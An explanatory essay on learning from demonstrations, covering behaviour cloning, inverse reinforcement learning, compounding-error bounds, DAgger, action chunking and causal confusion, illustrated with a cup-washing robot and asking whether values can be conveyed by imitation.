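# The limits of learning values from demonstrations: what imitation fails to convey and what demonstrations cost

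## What does it mean to teach a machine by showing it what to do?

Imitation learning, also called learning from demonstration, is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recorded examples of someone performing it. No programmer writes out the steps, and nobody has to score the machine's attempts. Robots learn to handle objects from recordings of people steering the robots, self-driving cars learn from recordings of drivers, and chatbots learn from example answers that people wrote.

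Teaching by demonstration also interests people who work on AI safety. A machine that acts among people needs skill, but it should also pursue what they want and avoid what they would not accept. Hardly anyone can write those things down completely, and nobody would have to if examples of good conduct conveyed them. Whether examples can do this depends on what a recording contains and what a learning method extracts from it.

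### States, actions and a cup to wash

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, uses one household instruction as its example throughout: find the cup, wash it, and put it in a specified place. The same chore can illustrate the basic terms. A *state* is the situation at one moment: where the cup and the gripper are, whether the tap is running, how much grease remains. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as closing the gripper or turning the tap. Real robots can rarely observe the whole state, since a camera image shows the cup's shape but leaves its weight and friction uncertain. Much of the theory ignores this difficulty.

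A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. When a greasy cup is under a running tap, a policy might give 0.8 to picking up the sponge and 0.2 to turning the cup. A *reward function* R(s, a) defines a goal by assigning a number to each action in each state. It might give ten points when a clean cup reaches the shelf and minus one for every litre of water. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in the task. A robot that issues five commands a second and takes two minutes to wash the cup has a horizon of 600.

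One run through the task, from the first state to the last, is a *trajectory*. Its probability, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, set it out, is a product in which the policy and the environment take turns:

p(trajectory) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The π terms come from the robot's policy and the rest from the kitchen. Because the two alternate, the states the robot meets later depend partly on its earlier actions, so a different policy in the same kitchen will lead to different states.

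*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to maximize the expected total reward. The total is the sum of γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) over the steps t, where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. This method requires someone to supply the reward function R.

Imitation learning starts with *demonstrations* instead of R. A demonstration is a recorded example of someone doing the task, listing each situation they met and the action they took in it. The *demonstrator* is the person or system being recorded. For a robot arm, the demonstrator often steers the arm remotely (teleoperation), so that the recording contains the arm's movements rather than those of a human hand. Such a recording shows that the demonstrator rinsed the cup twice, but not why they rinsed it again or what they would have minded.

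### Copying the actions

The simplest use of demonstrations is to treat them as a prediction exercise, with the state as the question and the demonstrator's action as the answer. This is *behaviour cloning*, which *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019), a survey, defines as supervised learning applied to demonstrations. The method cuts the recordings into N pairs of a state sᵢ and an action aᵢ, and adjusts the policy to minimise the average negative log-probability of the demonstrated actions:

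L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the same objective as a log-probability to maximise. When the objective is instead written as a sum to minimise, a pair adds about 0.11 if the policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The pairs where the policy gives the demonstrated action the lowest probability therefore influence training most.

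The method is convenient because it needs only state-action pairs, with no simulator, practice runs or reward. But the formula compares one action at a time with the record and has no term for what happens next. Suppose the demonstrator reached for the sponge and the policy gives that action a probability of 0.9. The loss on that pair is 0.11 whether the other 0.1 goes to reaching for the brush or to letting go of the cup above a tiled floor. The formula also averages over states that the demonstrator visited, while a robot at work visits states that its own actions bring about. Researchers call this difference between training and use *distribution shift*, and it is the reason small copying errors can compound.

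### Inferring the goal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) takes the same recordings and looks for the goal behind them. Arora and Doshi (2018), in a survey of the field, describe it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which spares the designer from specifying a reward by hand. In symbols, with π_D for the demonstrator's policy, IRL searches for a reward function R such that

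E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π_D ] ≥ E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π ] for every other policy π.

In words: by the lights of R, nobody could have done better than the demonstrator did.

Nobody can check every policy, and in practice the demonstrator's own policy is available only through a limited number of trajectories. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave a procedure for that case, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) walks through it. The designer first picks some measurable features of a state. For the cup these might be cleanliness, water used and pressure on the china. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights are what the algorithm must find. It begins with random weights and a random policy, then goes round a loop:

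1. Estimate how much reward the demonstrator's behaviour earns, and how much each policy in the pool earns.
2. Choose new weights that put the demonstrator as far ahead of those policies as possible.
3. Train a policy on the new weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, add it to the pool, and start again.

The method outputs a reward function, and the robot plans its behaviour with it. In this version, the reward can weigh only the features on the designer's list. If noise is not on the list, no choice of weights will make the robot quiet at night. Later researchers represented the reward with neural networks, which loosens that restriction.

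The difference between copying actions and inferring goals becomes clear when a machine moves to another kitchen. A cloned policy has learned which movements went with which recorded states, and those movements may work badly if the sink is on the other side. A reward for a clean cup on the shelf still applies, and a planner can work out a new way to earn it. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But planning needs a model of the kitchen or the chance to practise in it. The inferred reward also has to be the right one, and many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

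"Imitation learning" has two senses. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) and the 2019 survey count IRL as a category of imitation learning, whereas Sun and van der Schaar use the term only for direct copying and treat IRL as a separate approach. The wider sense, any method that trains a policy from demonstrations, is more useful here.

### From a van to a chatbot

Accounts of behaviour cloning often start with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University (Pomerleau, 1989). Sun and van der Schaar say it aimed to mimic human driving. That fits the later versions better than the first, which learned from calculated examples rather than from a human driver. Pomerleau generated 1,200 artificial road images and paired each with the steering curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. On new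 artificial images, the network came within two units of the correct steering output, on a 45-unit scale, about 90% of the time. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a person's driving, but warned that the examples would have to include recovery from mistakes as well as accurate driving.

Soon afterwards, ALVINN began learning from a human driver instead of artificial roads. One reason for the change was that artificial roads differed too much from real ones. A network trained on gentle artificial curves, for example, did badly when the test road turned sharply. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported that ALVINN could learn from a driver's responses in under five minutes, and Pomerleau (1991), in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural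 Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, gave the details. A person drove at about four miles an hour while the network trained with each camera image as the input and the person's steering direction as the target. The trained network then drove at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed. The target took the form of a bell-shaped curve over 30 steering directions, which Pomerleau interpreted as a probability density for the correct direction, making it very nearly a policy in the modern sense.

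In 2000 Ng and Russell studied how to infer the goal behind a demonstrator's actions, such as a driver's, rather than copy the actions themselves. They had two uses in mind, acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. A machine could therefore learn to drive well without its designers learning what the driver cares about.

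Behaviour cloning is also used to train language models. A language model is a policy over tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its output. In Sun and van der Schaar's formulation, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. If the state is "The color of the sky", the action "is" leads to the state "The color of the sky is". A demonstration is a prompt together with a good response. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model further to reproduce such responses by minimising the negative log-probability of each token given the text before it. This is the same loss L(π), with tokens in place of steering angles, and the horizon is the length of the response.

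Pre-training, the earlier and far larger stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, has the same form, but its demonstrators are whoever wrote the text, admirable or not. Sun and van der Schaar class training language models on human preferences as IRL, because it infers a reward from people's choices between two responses.

### Why values seemed teachable by example

Showing a machine what to do is attractive because it is hard to write a reward that produces the behaviour you want. If a robot gets one point per cup washed, its best policy is to wash the same cup all day. A penalty for using water stops that, but may also make a quick wipe with a dry cloth the best way to score. Each fix adds another number that someone has to choose. The Gradient's article gives an uncomfortable example from driving, where someone has to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than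 stop signs. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks what a person is optimising when riding a bicycle, which very few people could state even though plenty can demonstrate it.

*A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) recommends imitation where a reward function is difficult to specify, and Sun and van der Schaar include the helpfulness and harmlessness of a language model among such cases. ALVINN, a neural network that learned to drive, offered early evidence that imitation saves work. Pomerleau reported that half an hour of training matched what had taken other groups at Carnegie Mellon many months of programming and tuning. That half hour excludes the work of building the road generator, however, and ALVINN was learning to keep to the middle of a road, a task with a correct answer that a computer could calculate, which values lack.

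A robot that had learned a household's values from watching people wash up would at least act acceptably in situations that no recording contains, such as a cup with a crack in it or a child reaching into the sink. It would also respect prohibitions. Gao and colleagues define a task as a goal together with constraints on reaching it, and a *constraint* in the strict sense is a condition that the robot must not violate whatever the goal. For example, it must not pour boiling water while someone's hands are in the sink, however dirty the cup is. Finally, the robot would rank outcomes by how bad they are. A damp cup on the shelf is a nuisance, a broken one is a small loss, and a scalded hand is an injury. The robot needs this ranking when it can avoid dropping a cup only by splashing hot water towards a person. A policy could reproduce every recorded wash perfectly and still fail on all of this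 if the recordings contain no cracked cups, no hands in the way and no choices between bad outcomes.

Teaching values by demonstration has three limits. *Coverage*, the share of situations met in use that appear in the demonstrations, is incomplete for any task of interest. The reasons behind an action are ambiguous, because the same rinse may serve hygiene, habit or a dislike of the taste of soap. And demonstrations take money and effort. Gao and colleagues point out that practice on a real robot takes time, equipment and often a person to supervise it or reset the scene. Even for text, where no equipment is at risk, Sun and van der Schaar judge that asking users to write ideal responses at scale is prohibitively expensive.

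## Why do small copying errors grow when the learner acts on its own?

Distribution shift can get worse as a cloned policy acts. One wrong movement can put the policy in a state that no recording contains, where its output is little better than a guess. Another mistake is then more likely, and may take the policy further from the recorded states. Researchers call this growth *compounding error*. How fast errors compound depends largely on whether the learner can undo its mistakes and whether it picks from separate options, such as words, or sets a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle.

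### How the square of the horizon arises

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the harm from copying errors can grow with the square of the horizon. The result uses costs in place of rewards. A *cost* is a number between 0 and 1 for how bad an action is in a given state, and J(π) is the expected total cost of following policy π for T steps. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. An engineer can estimate ε from recordings kept out of training. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, the bound follows in four steps:

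1. Write εₜ for the probability of a mistake at step t. Since ε is the average, ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T = Tε.
2. Until its first mistake, the policy takes the same actions as the demonstrator and pays the same costs.
3. The probability of at least one mistake by step t is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, which is at most Tε.
4. After a mistake the policy might do anything, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. Each of the T steps then adds at most Tε to the demonstrator's expected cost.

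Adding up the T steps gives

J(π) ≤ J(π_D) + T²ε.

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps. If any mistake ruins the rest of the run, step t is bad with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and adding these probabilities gives about 37 bad steps on average. If the policy corrects every mistake at once, the average is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The same arithmetic for other cases:

| Chance of a mistake per step | Steps | Average bad steps if mistakes are permanent | Average bad steps if the policy corrects them at once |
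|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 19 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 600 | 149 | 0.6 |

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the permanent damage. The last row uses the cup-washing robot's horizon. The robot copies 99.9% of actions correctly but still spends a quarter of its time in runs that have already gone wrong.

Nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a problem in which the cloned policy's cost is (1 − Tε)J(π_D) + T²ε. This happens, for example, if the policy makes all its mistakes on the first step. An average error rate of ε then means a probability of Tε of a mistake on that step, and each run with such a mistake has a cost of T. They also cite a milder case, where a policy predicts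 each item of a sequence from the item before it. If the error rate is 1% when the previous item is correct, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items.

### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's own states

Pomerleau wanted ALVINN's examples to include recoveries, but it is hard to know which ones to record, because that depends on the mistakes the learner will make. Ross and colleagues let the learner find out by acting. Their algorithm, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

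1. Record the demonstrator doing the task, and clone a first policy from the recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the demonstrator label each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. Add the new labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

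Early policies make mistakes that lead to states a better policy would never reach, so the method's designers can let the demonstrator control some of the steps in the first few rounds. In their experiments, though, the version without this shared control often did best. Ross and Bagnell had earlier proposed two related methods. Forward training fits a separate policy for each time step, which is impractical for long tasks. SMILe gradually replaces the demonstrator with a random mixture of learned policies, some of which are worse than others.

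One test used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A person supplied the steering, and a linear controller learned to steer from the colours in a shrunken image of the screen. Cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. With SMILe, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

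In a Super Mario game, the demonstrator was a planning program that could compute the consequences of every move, and it always jumped well before an obstacle. The controller trained to copy it sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because no recording contained that position. More recordings of good play did not help. Methods that let the learner act during training did better, because they eventually recorded what the demonstrator would do in those positions.

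A mistake in either game had no consequences outside it. When the kart fell, the software put it back on the track. Researchers cannot collect labels this way for the moments after a car collides in traffic.

### When mistakes are recoverable

How much DAgger helps depends on *recoverability*. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When u is small, the demonstrator can always recover from a wrong action with little added cost.

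Ross and colleagues bound the learner's cost by replacing the learner with the demonstrator one step at a time. Start with a run in which the learner takes all T steps. Let the demonstrator take the last step instead, then the last two, and so on until the demonstrator takes them all. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most u times the probability that the two disagree at that step. Adding the T changes gives

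J(π) ≤ J(π_D) + uTε′,

where ε′ is the rate of disagreement in the states that the learner itself reaches. Cloning reduces disagreement only in the demonstrator's states. DAgger trains on the learner's states, so it reduces ε′ directly, although it may need a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T.

In the cup-washing example, the robot takes 600 steps and the disagreement rate is 0.1% by either measure. If the worst possible slip is a bad grip on the sponge, which takes the demonstrator ten steps to fix, u is 10 and DAgger's bound on the extra cost is 10 × 600 × 0.001 = 6. The bound for cloning is 600² × 0.001 = 360. If the robot can drop the cup on a tiled floor at the start, u is about 600 and both bounds are about 360. DAgger has the better guarantee when u is much smaller than T, provided it can make ε′ about as small as cloning makes ε. That may be harder because the learner's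 states are more varied.

Because u is a maximum, a single irreversible action available to the learner is enough to make it large. Such a guarantee is therefore more useful for clumsy mistakes than for injuries, the errors a household would most want the robot to avoid.

### Is cloning really so much worse?

For more than a decade, the two bounds seemed to show that cloning's errors grow quickly with the horizon and that questioning the demonstrator fixes this. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argued that much of the difference between the bounds came from how theorists had analysed cloning.

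In this setup, the learner chooses one of K candidate policies using n demonstrations of T steps each. *Regret* is the demonstrator's expected total reward minus the learner's. Under *dense rewards*, each step can earn up to 1, so a whole run can earn up to T. The older analysis bounds the error rate per step by roughly log K / n. It multiplies this by T because a mistake can happen at any step, and by T again because a mistake can spoil the whole run, which gives a regret bound of roughly T² log K / n.

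Foster and colleagues study whole runs instead. The loss from the previous section, the negative log-probability of each recorded action, adds up over the steps of a run, so minimising it maximises the probability of reproducing complete recordings. Suppose all the candidates are deterministic, and one of them departs from the demonstrator somewhere in one run out of 20. The chance that it agrees with 100 independent recordings from start to finish is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, however long the runs are. In general, with K candidates and n recordings, the probability that the learner departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run is at most about log K / n. A departure adds at most T, the length of the run, to the regret, so the regret grows at most linearly with the horizon.

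The bounds compare as follows, leaving out constants and writing μ for the recoverability measure u expressed in rewards:

| Method, with dense rewards and a deterministic demonstrator | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, older analysis | T² log K / n |
| DAgger | μT log K / n |
| Cloning with the log loss, one policy shared across all steps | T log K / n |
| Cloning with the log loss, a separate policy for each step | T² log k / n, with k candidates per step |

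When μ is about 1, DAgger and log-loss cloning have the same bound. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, no method of asking the demonstrator for labels during training can improve on log-loss cloning, even in benign environments. Asking for labels can still help in some cases, such as when the learner needs a separate policy for each time step.

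They trained demonstrators by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, then cloned them at several horizons. With rewards scaled so that longer runs could not earn more, regret stayed flat for the walker and fell slightly for the game as the horizon grew. Tests on text generation gave broadly similar but less tidy results.

The theorem applies only when the demonstrator is deterministic. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, quadratic growth can return under dense rewards unless mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense. The analysis also assumes *realizability*, meaning that the demonstrator's policy is among the K candidates. This assumption can fail when the demonstrator uses information the robot lacks. For example, a person washing up may act on the sound of the kettle or the memory that a guest has a cold. A robot policy that receives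 only the current camera image cannot reproduce that behavior, whatever its parameters.

Even where every assumption holds, the theorem limits only how often the learner departs from the demonstrator. With log K = 10 and 1,000 demonstrations, the limit is on the order of 1% of runs. The theorem does not restrict what the learner does in those runs. The proof assumes that the learner earns no reward from any of them, so a broken cup counts the same as a scalded hand.

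### Continuous actions

A robot arm sets forces and angles that can take any value in a range, whereas a language model picks each token from a finite list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that cloning can fail far more severely with continuous actions than with discrete ones, even in systems that seem to tolerate small errors.

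Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems that are *exponentially stable*, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast, as it does for a pendulum hanging in oil. The system is stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. The demonstrator is deterministic and *smooth*, so its action changes only slightly when the state does. They constructed problems of this kind in which every smooth, deterministic imitator makes a larger error when acting on its own than a learner can reach on the demonstrator's states, and the ratio between the two errors grows exponentially with the horizon. Adding random noise to the imitator's actions does not help if the noise is the same in every state.

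The proof uses two possible worlds, A and B, each with its own physics and its own demonstrator. Demonstrator A keeps system A steady but would destabilise system B, and demonstrator B keeps system B steady but would destabilise system A. The learner has too few recordings to tell which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems settle down by themselves, but it would be a poor copy of either demonstrator. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that any smooth policy that copies the demonstrations well will destabilise at least one of the systems, so that each deviation produces a larger one. An error that grew by 10% a step, for example, would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

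In a simulation of a hard example, an ordinary cloned network drifted further and further off course. Random commands, or no commands at all, produced larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate, and both approaches eventually did better than every learned policy in the comparison.

The result applies only to policies of a certain form, but it holds for any training method, including inverse reinforcement learning as well as cloning, unless the learner can practise in the environment or already knows the physics. It need not hold for more complicated policies, such as those that remember the past or whose randomness varies with the state. But if the system is unstable when left alone, like a broom balanced on a palm, then for some problems no method that learns from the recordings alone can avoid exponential error growth, whatever form the policy takes.

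With plain cloning, errors compound only to a limited extent if the recorded states are spread widely enough around the demonstrator's usual path, even in a system that needs constant control. The demonstrator's control must still be smooth and able to keep the system steady. Recordings that wander a little from the path show how the demonstrator responds to deviations in each direction. A very skilled demonstrator, who hardly ever deviates, may therefore provide worse training data than a slightly unsteady one.

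These results are compatible with those of Foster and colleagues because the two papers measure copying differently. Foster and colleagues rely on the learner matching the demonstrator's actions exactly in nearly every run, which is achievable when there is a finite list of options. But if the demonstrator turns a wheel by 12.37 degrees and the learner turns it by 12.38, the copy is excellent by any practical standard and still not an exact match, and this will happen at almost every step. Simchowitz and colleagues show that with continuous actions a learner cannot in general reach the exact agreement that the linear bound requires. It can only come close, and how much the remaining error matters depends on the physics.

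### Chunks of actions and deliberate disturbances

Robot engineers had adopted two practices that seemed to help before anyone could prove why. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from a single observation and carries out several of them *open-loop*, meaning without using new observations. The other is varying the conditions while recording demonstrations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that each practice prevents errors from compounding exponentially in suitable circumstances.

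Chunking is enough when the system is stable by itself. A policy that reacts at every step can amplify its last deviation by responding to it wrongly. A chunked policy does not react during a chunk, which gives the system time to settle. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only sets a target position for the hand, and the fast low-level controller that moves it there makes the combined system stable. A chunked policy also falls outside the class for which Simchowitz and colleagues proved exponential error, since most of its actions depend on an earlier state.

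Less forgiving systems need recordings that include the demonstrator's corrections. *Noise injection* produces these by adding small random disturbances to the demonstrator's commands while they work. The driving system ChauffeurNet learned from artificially disturbed trajectories for a similar reason. Zhang and colleagues found that noise of a fixed size, the same in every direction, is sufficient in theory. Unlike DAgger, noise injection does not require querying the demonstrator again each round. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as the methods that go back to the demonstrator. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, which sometimes did badly because its early policies moved so poorly.

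Their proofs assume that the demonstrator can recover from a bounded disturbance, which is the continuous counterpart of recoverability. Because the disturbances are small, the extra data cover how to get back to the usual path from nearby, but not what lies further away or which places there are dangerous.

### Does open-loop execution help for the reason usually given?

Chunking is usually thought to help because a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to compound its errors. Two groups tested this explanation in August 2026, and both found that something else matters at least as much.

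Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, suspected that the demonstrator's memory helps explain why robots can do better when they carry out several actions before looking again. Most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, whereas a person remembers what they have just tried and how long they have been waiting. The group trained policies that predicted 15 actions at a time and varied how many the robot carried out before looking again. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best on all four simulated tasks. With a scripted demonstrator that used only information available to the policy, success was highest, or nearly highest, when the robot looked again after every action.

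On one of the tasks, attaching a leg to a table, the researchers then gave the scripted demonstrator some human habits, such as pausing and making repeated attempts to line up the parts. Executing longer chunks of actions again worked better than executing shorter ones. In a typical failure, the robot kept lining itself up with the leg and never picked it up, because two frames could not show how often it had already done so. Longer chunks carried the robot past this ambiguous moment.

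If compounding error were the main reason for chunking, reducing it should remove the need for long chunks. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the table task in two ways:

- They used more demonstrations. With only 100, even the policy trained on the memoryless script did best when it executed four actions at a time. Between 200 and 1,000, extra data moved the optimum only slightly.
- They added three rounds of corrections, 40 per round, with a variant of DAgger in which the demonstrator takes over where a run starts to fail. The policy trained on the memoryless script shifted slightly towards shorter execution, and the one trained on the script with human habits did not noticeably shift.

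Giving the policy more memory had a larger effect. Zeng and colleagues had a real robot tip a single pill out of a bottle. With two frames of memory, it succeeded in 50% of trials when it executed two actions at a time and in 75% when it executed eight. With eight frames of memory, the order reversed, with 90% success for two actions at a time and 60% for eight. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the uncertainty ranges for 90% and 75% overlap, but a second real task and the simulations showed the same reversal.

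Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that, across 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, the camera image from ten steps earlier was the best predictor of a person's action. If people responded only to the present image, that image should have predicted best. The researchers then built policies that chose a new action at every step but based it on an old image. On these tasks, such policies did as well as chunked ones while making as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so the benefit of chunking cannot come from making fewer decisions. They also found that using older images reduces compounding error, and that a chunked policy gains some of the robustness of a group of models working together because it learns to predict actions at many different delays.

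Zhang and colleagues proved that chunking can prevent exponential growth in errors, and neither study refutes their theorem. The studies dispute how much of chunking's practical success the theorem explains, and the amount of data seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues had reported a task in which executing long chunks helped even with a memoryless demonstrator. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the training set may have been too small, or that discarding the demonstrator's failed runs distorted the remaining data.

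The demonstrator's memory also violates the realizability assumption behind the linear bound for cloning. A policy that receives only two frames cannot match a person who remembers the last minute, however many demonstrations it learns from.

### Learning to recover by practice

A learner that can practise may be able to work out how to recover from its errors without a person labelling the right actions. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, built a system to do this because methods such as DAgger are limited by human time. SAILOR starts from an ordinary cloned policy and adds two learned models. A *world model* predicts the results of a series of actions, and a *reward model* scores how closely those results resemble situations in the demonstrations. At each step, the cloned policy proposes a short plan. The system tests many small changes to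 the plan in the world model, picks the changes that score best, carries out the first action and plans again.

Both parts learn from the demonstrations and from the learner's own attempts, including its failures. The system also periodically trains the cloned policy on the corrected plans, which resembles a round of DAgger with the planner in place of the demonstrator.

Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door and stacking blocks. It outperformed cloned policies trained on the same demonstrations at every dataset size they tried. When they gave the cloned policy five to ten times as many demonstrations on some tasks, its success often levelled off at around 100 demonstrations and stayed below SAILOR's. More demonstrations of success evidently did not teach the cloned policy what SAILOR learned from practice.

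SAILOR needs no further human data, but it needs many attempts in the environment. In simulation, failed attempts do no damage. SAILOR's reward model measures how closely behaviour resembles the demonstrations. It can learn to recognise failures that the learner has already produced, and Jain and colleagues show it detecting a narrowly missed attempt to hang up a tool. But the score contains no separate information about harm, so the system cannot distinguish an unusual but harmless way of washing a cup from an unusual and dangerous one unless one resembles the demonstrations more than the other.

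## Does the learner pick up the reason for an action or only what went along with it?

A cloned policy can fail even in a familiar state if it has learned to respond to the wrong cue. Suppose a recording shows someone turning off the tap when the bowl is full. It also shows that the lamp over the sink was on and that their hand was already on the tap, but only the full bowl was the reason for the action. A policy shows *causal confusion* when it relies on a cue that accompanied the demonstrator's action but did not cause it.

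### A brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gave the first full account of the problem. In its main example, two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but on the road B brakes for pedestrians, while A brakes only when the light is already on.

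A driver who brakes holds the pedal down for a while, so the light is on in nearly every recorded frame of braking. The driver brakes with the light off only in the first frame of each stop, so a network that predicts braking from the light is wrong about once per stop. A light in a fixed place is also easier to detect than a pedestrian. Including the light in the input makes the clone worse because it can learn this shortcut. In the terms of the previous section, network A has a low error rate ε in the demonstrator's states and a high error rate ε′ in its own.

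Causal theory distinguishes the probability that the driver brakes when the light is on, p(brake | light on), from the probability that the driver brakes if somebody switches the light on by hand, p(brake | do(light on)). The first is close to 1 in the recordings. The second is no higher than the usual probability of braking, because drivers do not brake in response to the light. Cloning estimates the first probability, but a policy that chooses its own actions needs the second.

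De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the state in five simulated tasks. In the three Atari games, the action appeared as a number on the screen. Every policy predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. Policies trained without the previous action earned rewards that approached the demonstrator's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up.

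They also reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that saw the car's past path predicted held-out actions better than one that did not, but it drove only a little more than half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. The collision counts varied widely around those averages, but the network that saw the past path also did worse on distance and human interventions.

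### Repeating the last action

The previous action is a particularly common false cue, because people tend to continue what they are doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates. The rule "repeat the last action" is wrong only when the driver switches from braking to accelerating. In a sequence of 100 actions, it predicts 99 correctly, but a car that follows it never sets off. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the opposite failure, in which robots begin to brake and then keep braking.

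Wen and colleagues expect a policy to copy the previous action when the demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can work out the last action from what it observes. In driving, two camera frames are often enough, since together they show how the car is moving. In six simulated control tasks, they trained a small network to predict each next action from the previous nine actions alone. It predicted the clone's actions more accurately than the demonstrator's in every task. The clones that were most predictable relative to the demonstrator tended to earn the least reward. One walking robot fell because its knee stayed extended, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

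Validation on held-out recordings does not reveal the fault, because those recordings come from the same demonstrator and the last action predicts the next one there too. Engineers have to run the policy to find it. Wen and colleagues point to earlier work in which a policy given a longer history predicted held-out data better but earned less reward. An engineer who chose by validation error would pick that policy, even though it drives worse.

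A longer history can also help, as it did for the pill-tipping robot in the previous section. Memory gives a policy information that the demonstrator used, along with evidence of the last action. Wen and colleagues tried to separate the two by training a second network to recover the last action from the policy's internal encoding. They trained the policy to prevent this recovery, so it discarded information about the last action that did not help predict the next one. ChauffeurNet randomly withheld the car's past motion during training. Both methods require the designer to know which cue to suppress.

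### Finding the cause by intervening

De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy for cases where nobody knows the false cue in advance:

1. Describe each state by n separate factors, such as the brake light and the pedestrian. For images, a neural network learns the factors.
2. Train one network to predict the demonstrator's action with random subsets of the factors hidden. It then contains a policy for every possible subset.
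3. Find out which policy is right by intervening. Either ask the demonstrator what to do in states where the policies disagree most, or run the policies and compare their total rewards.
4. Use the results to estimate how much each factor matters, and keep the best subset.

The last step saves a lot of work, because 30 factors allow more than a billion subsets. In the car example, it is useful to ask the demonstrator what to do when a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off. A policy that relies on the light would drive on, while one that relies on the pedestrian would brake, so the demonstrator's answer shows which policy is right.

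On two simple control tasks, running the policies recovered most of the lost reward within tens of runs. Asking the demonstrator also helped, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands on one task to reach similar rewards. Of the two methods, only running the policies worked on the Atari games.

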